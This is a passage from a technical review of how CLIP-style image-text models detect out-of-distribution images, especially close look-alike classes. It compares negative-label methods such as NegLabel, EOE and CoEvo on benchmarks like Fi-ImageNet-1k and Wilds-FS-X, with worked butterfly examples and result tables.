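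Image retrieval can test this without class names as labels. *CLAY* (2026) measured how well image vectors find other pictures of the same fine-grained class, such as a dog breed. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100% when all matching pictures rank above all non-matching ones. The method in the last column uses CLIP's vectors but adapts the similarity measure to the attribute of interest.

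| Classes | CLIP-L | SigLIP-L | CLIP-L with CLAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 46.7 | 63.1 | 80.1 |
| Dogs | 49.1 | 68.8 | 87.0 |
| Instruments | 35.9 | 53.0 | 70.8 |
| Cars | 42.4 | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| Aircraft | 29.0 | 60.2 | 43.4 |

For dogs, CLAY raises precision from 49.1% to 87.0% using CLIP's features. CLIP's vectors must therefore already contain much of the information about dog breeds, even though ordinary cosine similarity uses it poorly. For cars and aircraft, CLAY remains well behind SigLIP-L, a newer image-text model. CLIP may have lost some of the relevant detail, or CLAY may have failed to recover it.

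Results with a linear probe support the same conclusion. On a texture dataset that supplied both the listed classes and the close outliers, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an AUROC of 59.63% with class names and 80.74% with the probe. On satellite images, AUROC rose from 72.50% to 96.32%. In both cases, CLIP's image vectors contained useful information that scoring with class names did not capture. The text side can therefore be a serious weakness in unfamiliar domains, even if it seems to matter little on NINCO.

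CLIPN provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Wang and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged and trained a second text encoder on "no" prompts, such as "a photo without" followed by a description. The detector compares each picture with a positive and a negative text for every class. One version, CLIPN-A, had the best score on Noda and colleagues' pooled close set. If other teams can reproduce that result, an unchanged image encoder can support much better detection of close classes. But CLIPN-A was only slightly ahead of MCM on ImageNet-X. Wang and colleagues also started from a version of CLIP trained on a different collection of pictures, so the second text encoder may not account for the whole difference.

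#### Would looking at parts of the picture help?

CLIP could also lose detail when it summarises a whole image in one vector. GL-MCM adds scores for smaller regions to the MCM score, so it should clearly outperform MCM alone if this is the main problem. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the two methods on three CLIP models, using SSB-hard and NINCO as close outliers for ImageNet-1K.

| CLIP model | MCM | GL-MCM | Gain |
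|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 68.06 | 69.41 | 1.35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.90 | 71.03 | 2.13 |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.28 | 73.94 | 0.66 |

Regional scores help a little, and they help least with the largest model. This result tests the idea only partly, because GL-MCM still compares each region with whole class names. A region that shows only a wing may match "monarch butterfly" well whether or not it contains the black line.

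### Are the classes simply hard to tell apart?

Viceroys probably score like monarchs partly because the two butterflies look alike. According to Galil and colleagues, scientists believe that the species evolved to resemble each other, which helps them repel common predators. Supervised classifiers also mistake most viceroys for monarchs, and because these classifiers do not use class names, shared words cannot explain their mistake.

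"Viceroy" is not an ImageNet-1K class, so "monarch" is the most sensible label available to these models. Detection is hard because the models are so confident in that label. Viceroys were among the few classes that reached the hardest severity level for most or all models.

Galil and colleagues did not measure how often people confuse the two butterflies, so the detectors' errors can't be compared directly with human errors. Results on other test sets suggest that look-alikes explain only part of the gap. CLIP detectors also do badly on ImageNet-OOD, whose makers kept only classes they could tell apart from known sibling classes.

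A class can be easy to recognise but still hard to reject as unknown. A supervised detector accepted nearly all of the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO as known, even though a classifier with "fur seal" among its labels recognised most of them.

### What happens when the correct name is missing?

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of a missing class name. They argue that image-text models still make a closed-set assumption, which is that every picture belongs to one of the available classes. This assumption comes from the limited set of training classes in an ordinary classifier, and from the user's list of class names in CLIP.

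They ran every picture in ImageNet-1K's validation set through the model twice:

1. In the first run, the model had all 1,000 names. The team kept the scores of the pictures it classified correctly.
2. In the second run, they removed each picture's correct name, leaving 999. Every answer was now wrong, so all 50,000 pictures counted as outliers.

They then measured how well the scores from the two runs could be separated. Both runs use the same pictures, so differences in style between photo collections cannot explain the results. The image encoder also produces the same vector for each picture in both runs.

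The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision figures. It shows the share of second-run pictures the model accepts at the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers from the first run. The calculation uses the softmax score, except for SigLIP, which does not use a softmax.

| Model | Correct in first run | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, cosine | Accepted without correct name |
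|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 79.7 | 72.2 | 69% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0 | 72.4 | 67% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 79.0 | 73.2 | 71% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8 | 79.2 | 65% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | – | 81.0 | 66% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9 | 81.6 | 62% |

All six models still accept well over half of the pictures after the correct name is removed. Better recognition helps only modestly. LanguageBind's classification accuracy is 16 points higher than CLIP's, but its softmax AUROC is only 4 points higher.

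When CLIP classifies a picture correctly, the correct name has the highest cosine, so removing that name cannot raise the picture's maximum cosine. The AUROC for the cosine score is still only 72.2% because AUROC compares different pictures, and some match a wrong name better than others match the right one.

#### Is the softmax to blame?

At a low temperature, the softmax can make the problem worse. Suppose the butterfly list does include "viceroy butterfly", and a viceroy picture has a cosine of 0.31 with that name, 0.30 with "monarch butterfly" and 0.20 with each of the other 998 names. At a temperature of 0.01, the two butterfly names split nearly all the weight, and the higher score is 0.72. If "viceroy butterfly" is deleted, "monarch butterfly" gets 0.96. The detector becomes more confident because the correct name no longer takes a share of the weight. At a temperature of 1, the same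 deletion lowers the top score slightly, as it should.

But the softmax cannot be the root cause. SigLIP scores each name separately, without normalizing the scores across names, and it still accepts about 66% of the pictures whose correct name is missing. The maximum cosine similarity has the same problem, and with CLIP it does worse than the softmax in this test.

Unlike Miller and colleagues, Galil and colleagues found that CLIP's raw cosine detected outliers better than the softmax did. Their different test setups may explain this. Miller and colleagues count only correctly classified pictures as ID, which favours the softmax because it separates CLIP's correct answers from its mistakes better than the cosine does, as Galil and colleagues also found. Galil and colleagues include all ID pictures, and many of their outliers are easy. On NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the two scores differ by only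 about a point.

#### Can the detector do without the missing name?

Miller and colleagues also added WordNet classes to the list that were related to ImageNet classes but were not their direct siblings. Both classification and the rejection of unknown classes got worse. The added names counted as classes to recognise, so outliers had more names they could wrongly match.

Negation does not solve the problem either, at least with the original CLIP. Wang and colleagues compared pictures of a dog and a cat with texts such as "a photo without the dog", and CLIP failed to match them correctly, so a user cannot just add "a butterfly that is not a monarch" to the list. Lee and colleagues use a general prompt such as "an unrelated object", but this probably does not help much here, because it should fit a viceroy about as badly as a monarch.

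Supplying the correct name is much more effective. In the early CIFAR experiment by Fort and colleagues, adding the names of the ten outlier classes closed about four-fifths of the gap to a perfect AUROC. The images and the encoder stayed the same, so most of the original errors in that test came from the incomplete list of names. The remaining errors could come from imprecise names, missing image detail or genuine look-alikes.

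## Does adding names for unknown classes close the gap?

Adding names for unknown classes helps CLIP-based detectors reject more outliers, but it doesn't close the gap between near and distant ones. General word lists help most with distant outliers, so they can widen the gap. Lists of classes closely related to the ID classes narrow it, but do little for distant outliers. Recent models make few errors when given the exact names of the test classes, but a user would not have those names in advance.

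### How NegLabel uses 10,000 extra names

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, proposed NegLabel, which many later methods build on. It compares each picture with the $K$ ID names and with $M$ negative labels. If $s_i$ is the cosine with the $i$-th ID name and $n_j$ the cosine with the $j$-th negative label, the score is

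$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on ID names. The defaults are 10,000 negative labels and a temperature of 0.01. The negative labels affect only this score, and the predicted class still comes from the ID list. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, extra names did harm because they counted as classes to recognise. With negative labels, a match with an extra name lowers the picture's score.

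The numerator sums over all the ID names, so the score doesn't drop when CLIP matches an image about equally well to two listed classes, such as husky and malamute. This may also explain why NegLabel still works well when the image style changes. When Jiang and colleagues used sketches of ImageNet classes as the ID images, the share of distant outliers that NegLabel missed rose only from 25.4% to 27.4%, while MCM's rose from 43.9% to 70.1%.

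The negative labels come from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. For each candidate word $w$, the mining rule computes a distance to the ID names $t_k$ with CLIP's text encoder $T$,

$$d(w) = \text{percentile}_{5}\bigl\{-\cos(T(w), T(t_k))\bigr\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

and keeps the 10,000 words with the largest distance. Using the 5th percentile instead of the minimum prevents a few unusual ID names from distorting the choice. With 1,000 ID names, it means that the rule ignores roughly the 50 closest names, so a word can resemble a handful of ID names and still pass. Most near relatives probably fail anyway. Rozumnyi and colleagues count 79,403 candidates in WordNet, so only about one in eight gets through, and a butterfly name resembles many other listed animals besides the monarch.

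### The two butterflies again

In the invented butterfly example, a monarch picture has a cosine of 0.31 with "monarch butterfly", a viceroy picture has 0.30, and both have 0.20 with the other 999 names. Suppose NegLabel adds 10,000 distant names, each with a cosine of 0.20 to both pictures. After dividing every term by $e^{20}$, the viceroy's score is

$$\frac{e^{10} + 999}{e^{10} + 999 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.70$$

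Next, suppose someone adds "viceroy butterfly", which has a cosine of 0.31 with the viceroy picture and 0.29 with the monarch picture. This adds $e^{11}$ to the viceroy's denominator and $e^{9}$ to the monarch's.

| Picture | MCM, τ = 0.01 | 10,000 distant names | Distant names and "viceroy butterfly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Viceroy | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Adding the distant names increases the difference between the two scores from 0.02 to 0.16 but doesn't improve detection. These names match every picture equally well, so they never change which of two pictures scores higher, and AUROC and FPR@95 stay the same. Adding the viceroy's own name does help, because it takes a much larger share of the total for the viceroy picture than for the monarch picture.

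Adding names also lowers the scores of ID pictures. The monarch's score drops from 0.86 to 0.77 because it resembles a viceroy too. A worn monarch with a cosine of 0.29 to both names would drop from 0.48 to 0.33. If many ID pictures lose this much, the detector needs a lower threshold to keep accepting 95% of them, and more outliers get through.

The calculation above leaves out NegLabel's grouping step. By default, NegLabel splits the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. This limits the effect on the score when an ID picture happens to match a negative label. On four distant test sets, grouping lowered the average FPR@95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

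For close outliers, however, grouping could weaken the effect of the one correct name, because that name is in only one group. In the example, adding it would lower the viceroy's average score only from 0.996 to 0.989. A faint monarch, with cosines of 0.28 to its own name and 0.26 to the viceroy's, would score 0.975 and look more like an outlier than the viceroy. Without groups, the monarch would score 0.28 and the viceroy 0.25, so the viceroy would correctly look more like the outlier.

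### Why distant names mainly catch distant outliers

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of negative labels with a simplified detector that only counts how many of them a picture matches. An ID picture matches each label with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with probability $p_2$, independently of the other labels. For large $M$, when the detector accepts a share $\lambda$ of ID pictures, the share of outliers it accepts is

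$$\text{FPR}_\lambda = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\Phi^{-1}(\lambda) - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If outliers match more often than ID pictures, adding labels lowers the error. For example, with 10,000 labels, an ID picture that matches 1% of them and an outlier that matches 1.2%, FPR@95 is 37%. If the outlier matches 1.01%, it is 94%. If the two probabilities are equal, it is 95% however many labels the list has.

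Distant words probably match a viceroy about as often as they match a monarch, so the formula predicts almost no benefit for this pair. The formula also overestimates the benefit for other outliers, because related words tend to match the same pictures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that extra labels eventually stop helping.

Their experiments on distant outliers show that added words can be too far from the ID names. The 100 farthest words gave an AUROC of 53.2%, close to chance, while 100 random words gave 90.3%. With 10,000 words, mining gave a lower FPR@95 than random choice, 25.4% against 34.7%. With 50,000 mined words, the FPR@95 rose again to 31.7%.

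The result also depends on the wording around each name. The 25.4% figure comes from prompts of the form "The nice dalmatian." With "A photo of a dalmatian.", NegLabel let through 36.8%, which reduces its advantage over MCM from about 19 points to 7.

### Names from a language model, and "no" prompts

Instead of searching a dictionary, one can ask a language model which unlisted classes might cause confusion. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their version of this EOE. It has three prompts:

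- The far prompt asks the model to group the ID classes into broad categories and name things that look like them but are unrelated.
- The near prompt asks for look-alikes of each ID class from "broader and different domains".
- The fine-grained prompt asks for other members of the same group, such as bird species missing from the list.

Despite its name, the near prompt therefore steers the model away from the most closely related classes. Choosing the right prompt also requires some knowledge of the likely outliers, a limitation that Cao and colleagues mention.

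The generated name need not be correct. In one of their examples, the language model suggests "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives match it better than any ID name. The score subtracts part of the best outlier match from the best ID match:

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i \in \text{ID}} q_i(x) - \beta \max_{j \in \text{outliers}} q_j(x)$$

Here $q$ is the softmax share over all names at a temperature of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

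CLIPN does not use outlier names. It learns "no" prompts instead, so a picture of a viceroy can match a text meaning "not a monarch" even if nobody thought to list viceroys. However, training the extra text encoder requires a large additional collection of captioned pictures.

Cao and colleagues compared these approaches on collections of closely related classes: bird species, car models, dishes and pet breeds. They put about half of the classes in each collection on the ID list and used the rest as outliers. The table gives FPR@95 in percent. In the last column, the detector also has the true names of the outlier classes.

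| Collection | MCM | CLIPN | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.6 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| Cars | 84.0 | 53.3 | 76.8 | 58.3 |
| Food | 43.4 | 43.3 | 38.0 | 11.3 |
| Pets | 63.9 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| Mean | 68.7 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 40.0 |

On cars, CLIPN let through fewer outliers than the detector given the unknown classes' true names, although CLIPN's AUROC was slightly lower. Even with those names, the detector let through more than half of the unknown birds and cars. This suggests that names alone are not enough to separate classes that differ in small details.

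However, the scoring formula may account for some of these errors. At a temperature of 1, EOE gives the best outlier name only a quarter of the weight of the best ID name. In the butterfly example, adding the viceroy's name would increase the monarch's lead in cosine similarity from 0.010 to 0.015, or to 0.030 if the name had full weight. If Cao and colleagues used the EOE formula for the last column, another formula might make fewer errors with the same names. Jiang and colleagues found that temperature had a very large effect on distant outliers. With the true names, the NegLabel formula let through 64.2% of them at a temperature of 1 but only 14.7% at 0.01.

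### Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers from ImageNet's label errors

Rozumnyi and colleagues (September 2026) provide the most detailed comparison of word lists on close outliers. Their test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, contains 655 pictures from ImageNet-1K's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes, despite their labels. For example, a picture of a Denison barb, a small fish, has the label "electric ray". Others show a tayra labelled as a weasel, a concert tuba labelled as a French horn and a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one.

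These mislabelled pictures are hard outliers because ImageNet's human checkers already mistook them for a listed class. They also come from the same collection as the ID pictures, so differences in style give a detector little help.

Rozumnyi and colleagues started from an earlier project that relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. They then checked each of these pictures as follows:

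1. Two trained annotators judged the picture independently. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ID classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label.
2. If both annotators reached the same verdict, it was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. All three had to agree, or the picture counted as ambiguous.

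A picture counted as an outlier only if it showed an object the annotators could name and no ImageNet-1K object, even in the background. They found 655 outliers from 522 classes. Another 962 pictures did show an ImageNet-1K class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The annotators marked 358 of the outliers as fine-grained, meaning closely related to the class in the original label. Some of the others are unrelated to their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

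Supervised classifiers do badly on this set. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 of them with 21 detection scores each, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, from a linear probe on DINOv3. EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of the outliers here, compared with 16.9% in NINCO. This may be because ImageNet's training pictures contain similar errors, though the experiment did not test this. A classifier trained on tayras labelled "weasel" has learned to accept them. Zero-shot models do not have this particular problem.

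### What each word list achieves

Rozumnyi and colleagues also ran eight image-text models with several lists of negative labels. They used the NegLabel formula without groups, except for EOE. Their WordNet list contains the 5,000 words farthest from the ID names. For the sibling list of about 19,600 names, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 classes that people could easily confuse with each ID class, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd". The table shows FPR@95 in percent on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The "no negatives" column gives the best of seven scores for each model.

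| Model | No negatives | WordNet | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 33.6 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 74.7 | 21.5 |
| AIMv2-L | 82.9 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 72.2 | 15.1 |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 66.7 | 8.2 |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
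| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 68.2 | 8.7 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 66.6 | 7.8 |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8 | 68.9 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 64.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean | 77.8 | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 13.8 |

Adding WordNet names lowers the average error by only 3 points and makes two models worse. Adding sibling names lowers it by 19 points, and combining them with WordNet names brings no further improvement on average. With the sibling list, all but one of the models do better than the best supervised classifier.

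The EOE column uses the fine-grained prompt. With the near prompt, EOE's average error was 83.4%, worse than MCM's 79.7%. On the pictures marked as fine-grained, its error was 94.9%, about what a detector would get by guessing. The error therefore depends heavily on both the prompt's wording and chance. Across repeated runs of the fine-grained prompt, the average error had a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

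The same lists give different results on other test sets. These figures are averages over the eight models.

| Test set | MCM | WordNet | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 41.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 35.3 | – |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
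| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |

With MCM, the average error is 20 points higher on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the two hand-cleaned sets, than on the two distant sets at the top. WordNet names widen this gap to 40 points because they remove most of the errors on distant outliers. Sibling names narrow it to 5 points, but the detector then lets through slightly more distant outliers than MCM does. The combined list leaves a gap of 27 points, but it has the lowest error on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD and still does well on distant outliers.

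### Is vocabulary the bottleneck?

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current image-text models represent the pictures well enough, and that the bottleneck is finding the right negative labels. The main evidence is the drop from 58.6% with siblings to 13.8% with the true names. Both conditions use the same models and pictures, so the drop must come from the negative labels.

With 655 pictures, the margin of error for a measured rate is less than 4 points either way, so the test set is large enough to show a 45-point difference. How the pictures were chosen is a bigger concern, since pictures that fooled human checkers are not typical close outliers. But the true names also greatly reduce errors on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose makers chose pictures in other ways.

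The result with the true names is harder to interpret. As Rozumnyi and colleagues say, this condition is a lower bound on the error, and no one could use it in practice. The detector only has to choose between 1,000 ID names and 522 added names, all for classes in the test. The annotators also discarded every picture they could not name, so the remaining outliers may be unusually easy to match with a name. That would make the result look better than it would on a random sample of unknown objects.

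Unlike the sibling list, the true-name list contains the right names and leaves out thousands of wrong ones that ID pictures might match. Suppose the butterfly list keeps the right name but gains 19 other butterfly names, each with a cosine of 0.28 to both pictures. The monarch's score then drops from 0.77 to 0.45, which makes it look much more like an outlier, and the viceroy's drops from 0.25 to 0.15.

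Adding too many names may increase the error on Fi-ImageNet-1k. When Rozumnyi and colleagues merged ten sets of generated sibling names, the error stayed near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class. It rose to 60.9% with all of them, about 74 per class, even though the full list must cover at least as many of the unknown classes. But on NINCO, the error fell from 49.9% with 5 names per class to 40.6% with 60.

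Adding the 522 true names to the full sibling list would separate the effect of missing names from that of surplus names. If the error stayed near 14%, missing names would be the main problem. If it rose to 40% or more, surplus names would be causing much of the error, and a longer list would not be enough.

The image-text model also matters. With the same true names, CLIP-B/16 lets through 33.6% of the outliers and SigLIP2-g only 6.0%. Cao and colleagues also used CLIP-B/16 and got a similar average with true names, 40.0%, despite using a different formula and pictures. So the original CLIP would still make many errors with a complete list of names, while for the newer models, getting a complete list seems to be the larger problem, at least for objects that people can name.

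GPT-5.4 wrote the sibling names, and it also described the pictures to the annotators before they chose the outlier labels. If it tends to use the same names in both tasks, its sibling list has an advantage over WordNet that a list from another language model might not have. GPT-5.4 played no part in building ImageNet-OOD, and siblings still beat WordNet there by 11 points, compared with 16 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

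### Do the word lists already contain the test classes?

If a negative list happens to include the names of the test outliers, the detector gets some of the benefit of being given the true names. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus may cover these names. They consider this fair if the corpus is large enough, since CLIP may also have seen the test classes during training. They do not report how many test classes are among their 10,000 negative labels.

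The classes of SSB-hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD are all WordNet entries, so the full set of WordNet nouns should include all or nearly all of their names. The benefit depends on how many of these names remain after the mining rule removes words close to the ID names. On ImageNet-OOD, the mined list gave 66.3%, no better than MCM and far from the 17.0% with true names. Mining probably removed most of the useful names there, although some could remain without having much effect.

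Results may differ for distant sets. The table compares NegLabel's usual list with the true class names on CLIP-B/16, using FPR@95 figures from Jiang and colleagues.

| Test set | NegLabel | True names |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| SUN | 20.5 | 7.1 |
| Places | 35.6 | 25.3 |
| Textures | 43.6 | 24.9 |

On iNaturalist, the mined list is almost as good as the true names. A list of only the 200 farthest words let through 2.6% of these plant pictures, compared with 50.9% of the pictures from SUN. Those 200 words probably include many plant names, since ImageNet-1K has few plants. The result doesn't show whether they are the names of the test species, because a related plant name might work just as well.

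The source of the words also matters. When Jiang and colleagues mined their labels from English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet, the average error on the four sets rose from 25.4% to 47.8%, which is worse than MCM. On iNaturalist it rose from 1.9% to 20.9%. WordNet may contain more words for visible objects, so the difference does not prove that overlap with the test classes causes the gain. But a good result with WordNet may not carry over to another vocabulary.

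A simple, direct check would be to count the test classes whose name or synonym appears in the mined list, then remove those words and repeat the test. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that developers add likely outlier names by hand. That is sensible for a real application, but on a benchmark it would turn the test into the true-name condition.

### Finding closer names

Several methods from 2026 try to choose better negative labels. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that simple mining rules handle difficult false negatives badly, and corrects for the bias of drawing labels from an unreliable pool. *NegAS* (2026), a method for finding unknown objects within a picture, takes candidates from a language model and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the ID labels. Read literally, this rule compares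 each candidate only with the ID label least like it, so "viceroy butterfly" could pass because it is very unlike "school bus", even if "monarch butterfly" is also an ID label.

CoEvo, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, changes the list while the detector is running. It starts with NegLabel's negative labels and also stores the vectors of test pictures that it has judged with confidence. For each new picture, it works as follows:

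1. It computes one score from the names and one from the stored pictures, and takes a weighted average.
2. It compares this average with a threshold $\delta$. A score above $\delta + \gamma(1-\delta)$ counts as a confident ID verdict, and one below $\delta - \gamma(1-\delta)$ as a confident outlier verdict. Scores in between change nothing.
3. After an outlier verdict, it adds the words closest to the picture to the negative labels. After an ID verdict, it adds words far from the picture.
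4. It stores the picture's vector if there is room or if it is a clearer example than one already stored, and then computes the final score.

With ImageNet-1K as the ID list, Tang and colleagues report improving AUROC by 1.33% over strong negative-label methods and reducing FPR@95 by 45.98%. The second figure must be a relative reduction if the baseline FPR@95 is close to NegLabel's 25.4%. Neither figure shows performance on close outliers separately from distant ones.

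CoEvo looks for nearby words only after it has rejected a picture, which is a problem for close outliers. In the butterfly example, the viceroy scores 0.70 before its name is on the list. With $\delta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.5, CoEvo treats a picture as a confident outlier only if it scores below 0.25, so this picture would not add "viceroy butterfly". A less typical viceroy might score low enough to add the name, which would make later viceroys easier to detect. The result could therefore depend on which pictures arrive first. An unusual monarch could also trigger the search and add another name for its own species to the negative labels, which would lower the scores of later monarchs.

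## Does the pattern hold for wildlife, satellite, texture and medical images?

On satellite and texture images, CLIP-based detectors also do much worse with close outliers than with distant ones. Medical models have similar trouble with unlisted diseases, but some also accept distant outliers. In these fields the models are often poor at recognising even the listed classes, which causes errors that have little to do with closeness.

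### Camera traps and satellite images

Noda and colleagues built a third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, from two image collections with natural changes in appearance. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from camera traps, which look different at new camera locations. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, which look different from year to year.

The listed classes in Wilds-FS-X are a random selection of 91 of iWildCam's 181 animals and 31 of FMoW's 62 kinds of site. The remaining classes are outliers, as are iWildCam's "empty" frames, which show no animal. Unlike ImageNet-X's split, this one doesn't account for how closely the classes are related, so some outlier animals may have a close relative among the listed classes while others have none. Wilds-FS-X has no distant set, so it can't be used to compare how well detectors handle close and distant outliers.

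The table gives AUROC and classification accuracy in percent. Each accuracy cell has one figure for the original cameras or years and one for the new ones.

| Detector | iWildCam AUROC | iWildCam accuracy | FMoW AUROC | FMoW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 78.74 | 7.6 / 14.7 | 53.73 | 20.1 / 22.6 |
| MCM | 76.42 | 7.6 / 14.7 | 52.80 | 20.1 / 22.6 |
| GL-MCM | 72.46 | 7.6 / 14.7 | 52.85 | 20.1 / 22.6 |
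| CoOp (few-shot) | 71.35 | 40.8 / 41.4 | 56.44 | 38.0 / 39.5 |
| LoCoOp (few-shot) | 65.50 | 45.4 / 43.1 | 55.99 | 38.6 / 40.3 |
| EOE | 62.71 | 7.6 / 14.7 | 55.45 | 20.1 / 22.6 |
| CLIPN-A | 61.60 | 7.6 / 14.7 | 55.89 | 20.1 / 22.6 |
| IDPrompt (few-shot) | 60.18 | 9.3 / 12.4 | 51.37 | 24.9 / 27.6 |
| NegPrompt (few-shot) | 57.62 | 36.2 / 37.5 | 56.33 | 35.6 / 37.9 |

On FMoW, every detector performs close to chance. On iWildCam, the scores vary widely, and the detectors rank very differently than they do on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt drops from first place to last, and NegLabel rises from eighth to first.

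### Recognition failure and novelty failure

The low accuracies point to recognition failure, a problem that ImageNet mostly hides. In a recognition failure, the detector can't reliably match pictures of the listed classes with their own names, so known pictures score little higher than unknown ones. In a novelty failure, it recognises the listed classes but also accepts their look-alikes, as with the monarch and the viceroy. Adding the missing names can help with a novelty failure, but it does much less for a recognition failure because the model can't reliably match pictures even with the names it already has.

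A rough calculation, which is not a published result, shows how much poor recognition can cost. Let $a$ be the share of ID pictures that the model classifies correctly. AUROC is then a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that a correctly classified ID picture scores higher than a random outlier, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same probability for a misclassified one. Zero-shot accuracy on FMoW is about 22% over all the ID pictures. If misclassified pictures score just like outliers, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.5 and AUROC can't exceed 61%, even if the detector ranks every correctly classified picture perfectly. With CLIP's 67% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the same assumption gives a limit of about 84%.

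On iWildCam, accuracy is about 13% and the limit would be 57%, yet MCM reaches an AUROC of 76%. Its misclassified animals must therefore score higher than outliers at least 73% of the time. The detector is responding to something other than species, likely whether the frame is empty. An image of bare forest floor may match every animal name poorly, while an image of an antelope matches several antelope names fairly well. If half the outliers were empty frames and MCM's AUROC on those were 95%, its AUROC on unknown animals would be only 58%. Separate results for empty frames and unknown animals would show whether empty frames explain the high score.

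The failure to detect outliers is also clear in other image collections. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests a model on NCT-CRC, a collection of bowel tissue images. Without the paper's three additions, the model classified 97.1% of the listed tissue types correctly but still let through 52.6% of outliers. With all three, it let through 37.6%, while accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

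Supervised networks can fail in the same way. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed food and foreign objects in an industrial sorting machine. Their ResNet-18 classified 95.5% of pictures correctly on a task with seven almond classes. The best detector they compared on that network still accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 90.6% of wood pellets. Wood pellets are not a food, so the failure can extend well beyond closely related classes.

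### Why did training improve accuracy but not detection?

CoOp uses the same score as MCM but learns the wording around the class names from 16 labelled images per class. On iWildCam, this raised accuracy by about 27 to 33 points but lowered AUROC by 5 points. LoCoOp uses the GL-MCM score, and its AUROC was 7 points lower than GL-MCM's. Noda and colleagues conclude that the extra training makes subtle differences between known and unknown classes harder to detect.

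Accuracy depends only on which listed name matches a picture best, while AUROC compares different pictures. Suppose "impala" and "kudu" are on the list and "waterbuck", another antelope, is not. In this invented example, training makes the detector classify the impala correctly:

| Picture | Cosines before training (impala, kudu) | Cosines after training (impala, kudu) |
|---|---|---|
| Impala | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.31, 0.26 |
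| Waterbuck | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.27 |

But the difference between the two pictures' highest cosines shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01. CoOp's training raises the correct name's score relative to the other listed names, but it includes no pictures of unlisted animals, so nothing in it keeps the waterbuck's score low.

The learned prompts might also fit camera-trap pictures in general, which would raise the scores of empty frames. This explanation is less convincing for LoCoOp, which trains on background regions as outliers and so should be better at rejecting empty frames. The settings may also matter, since the team took them from earlier studies instead of tuning them for wildlife.

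Training doesn't always harm detection. On FMoW, the three highest AUROCs belong to few-shot methods, although CoOp is only 3.6 points above MCM.

### Satellite and texture classes

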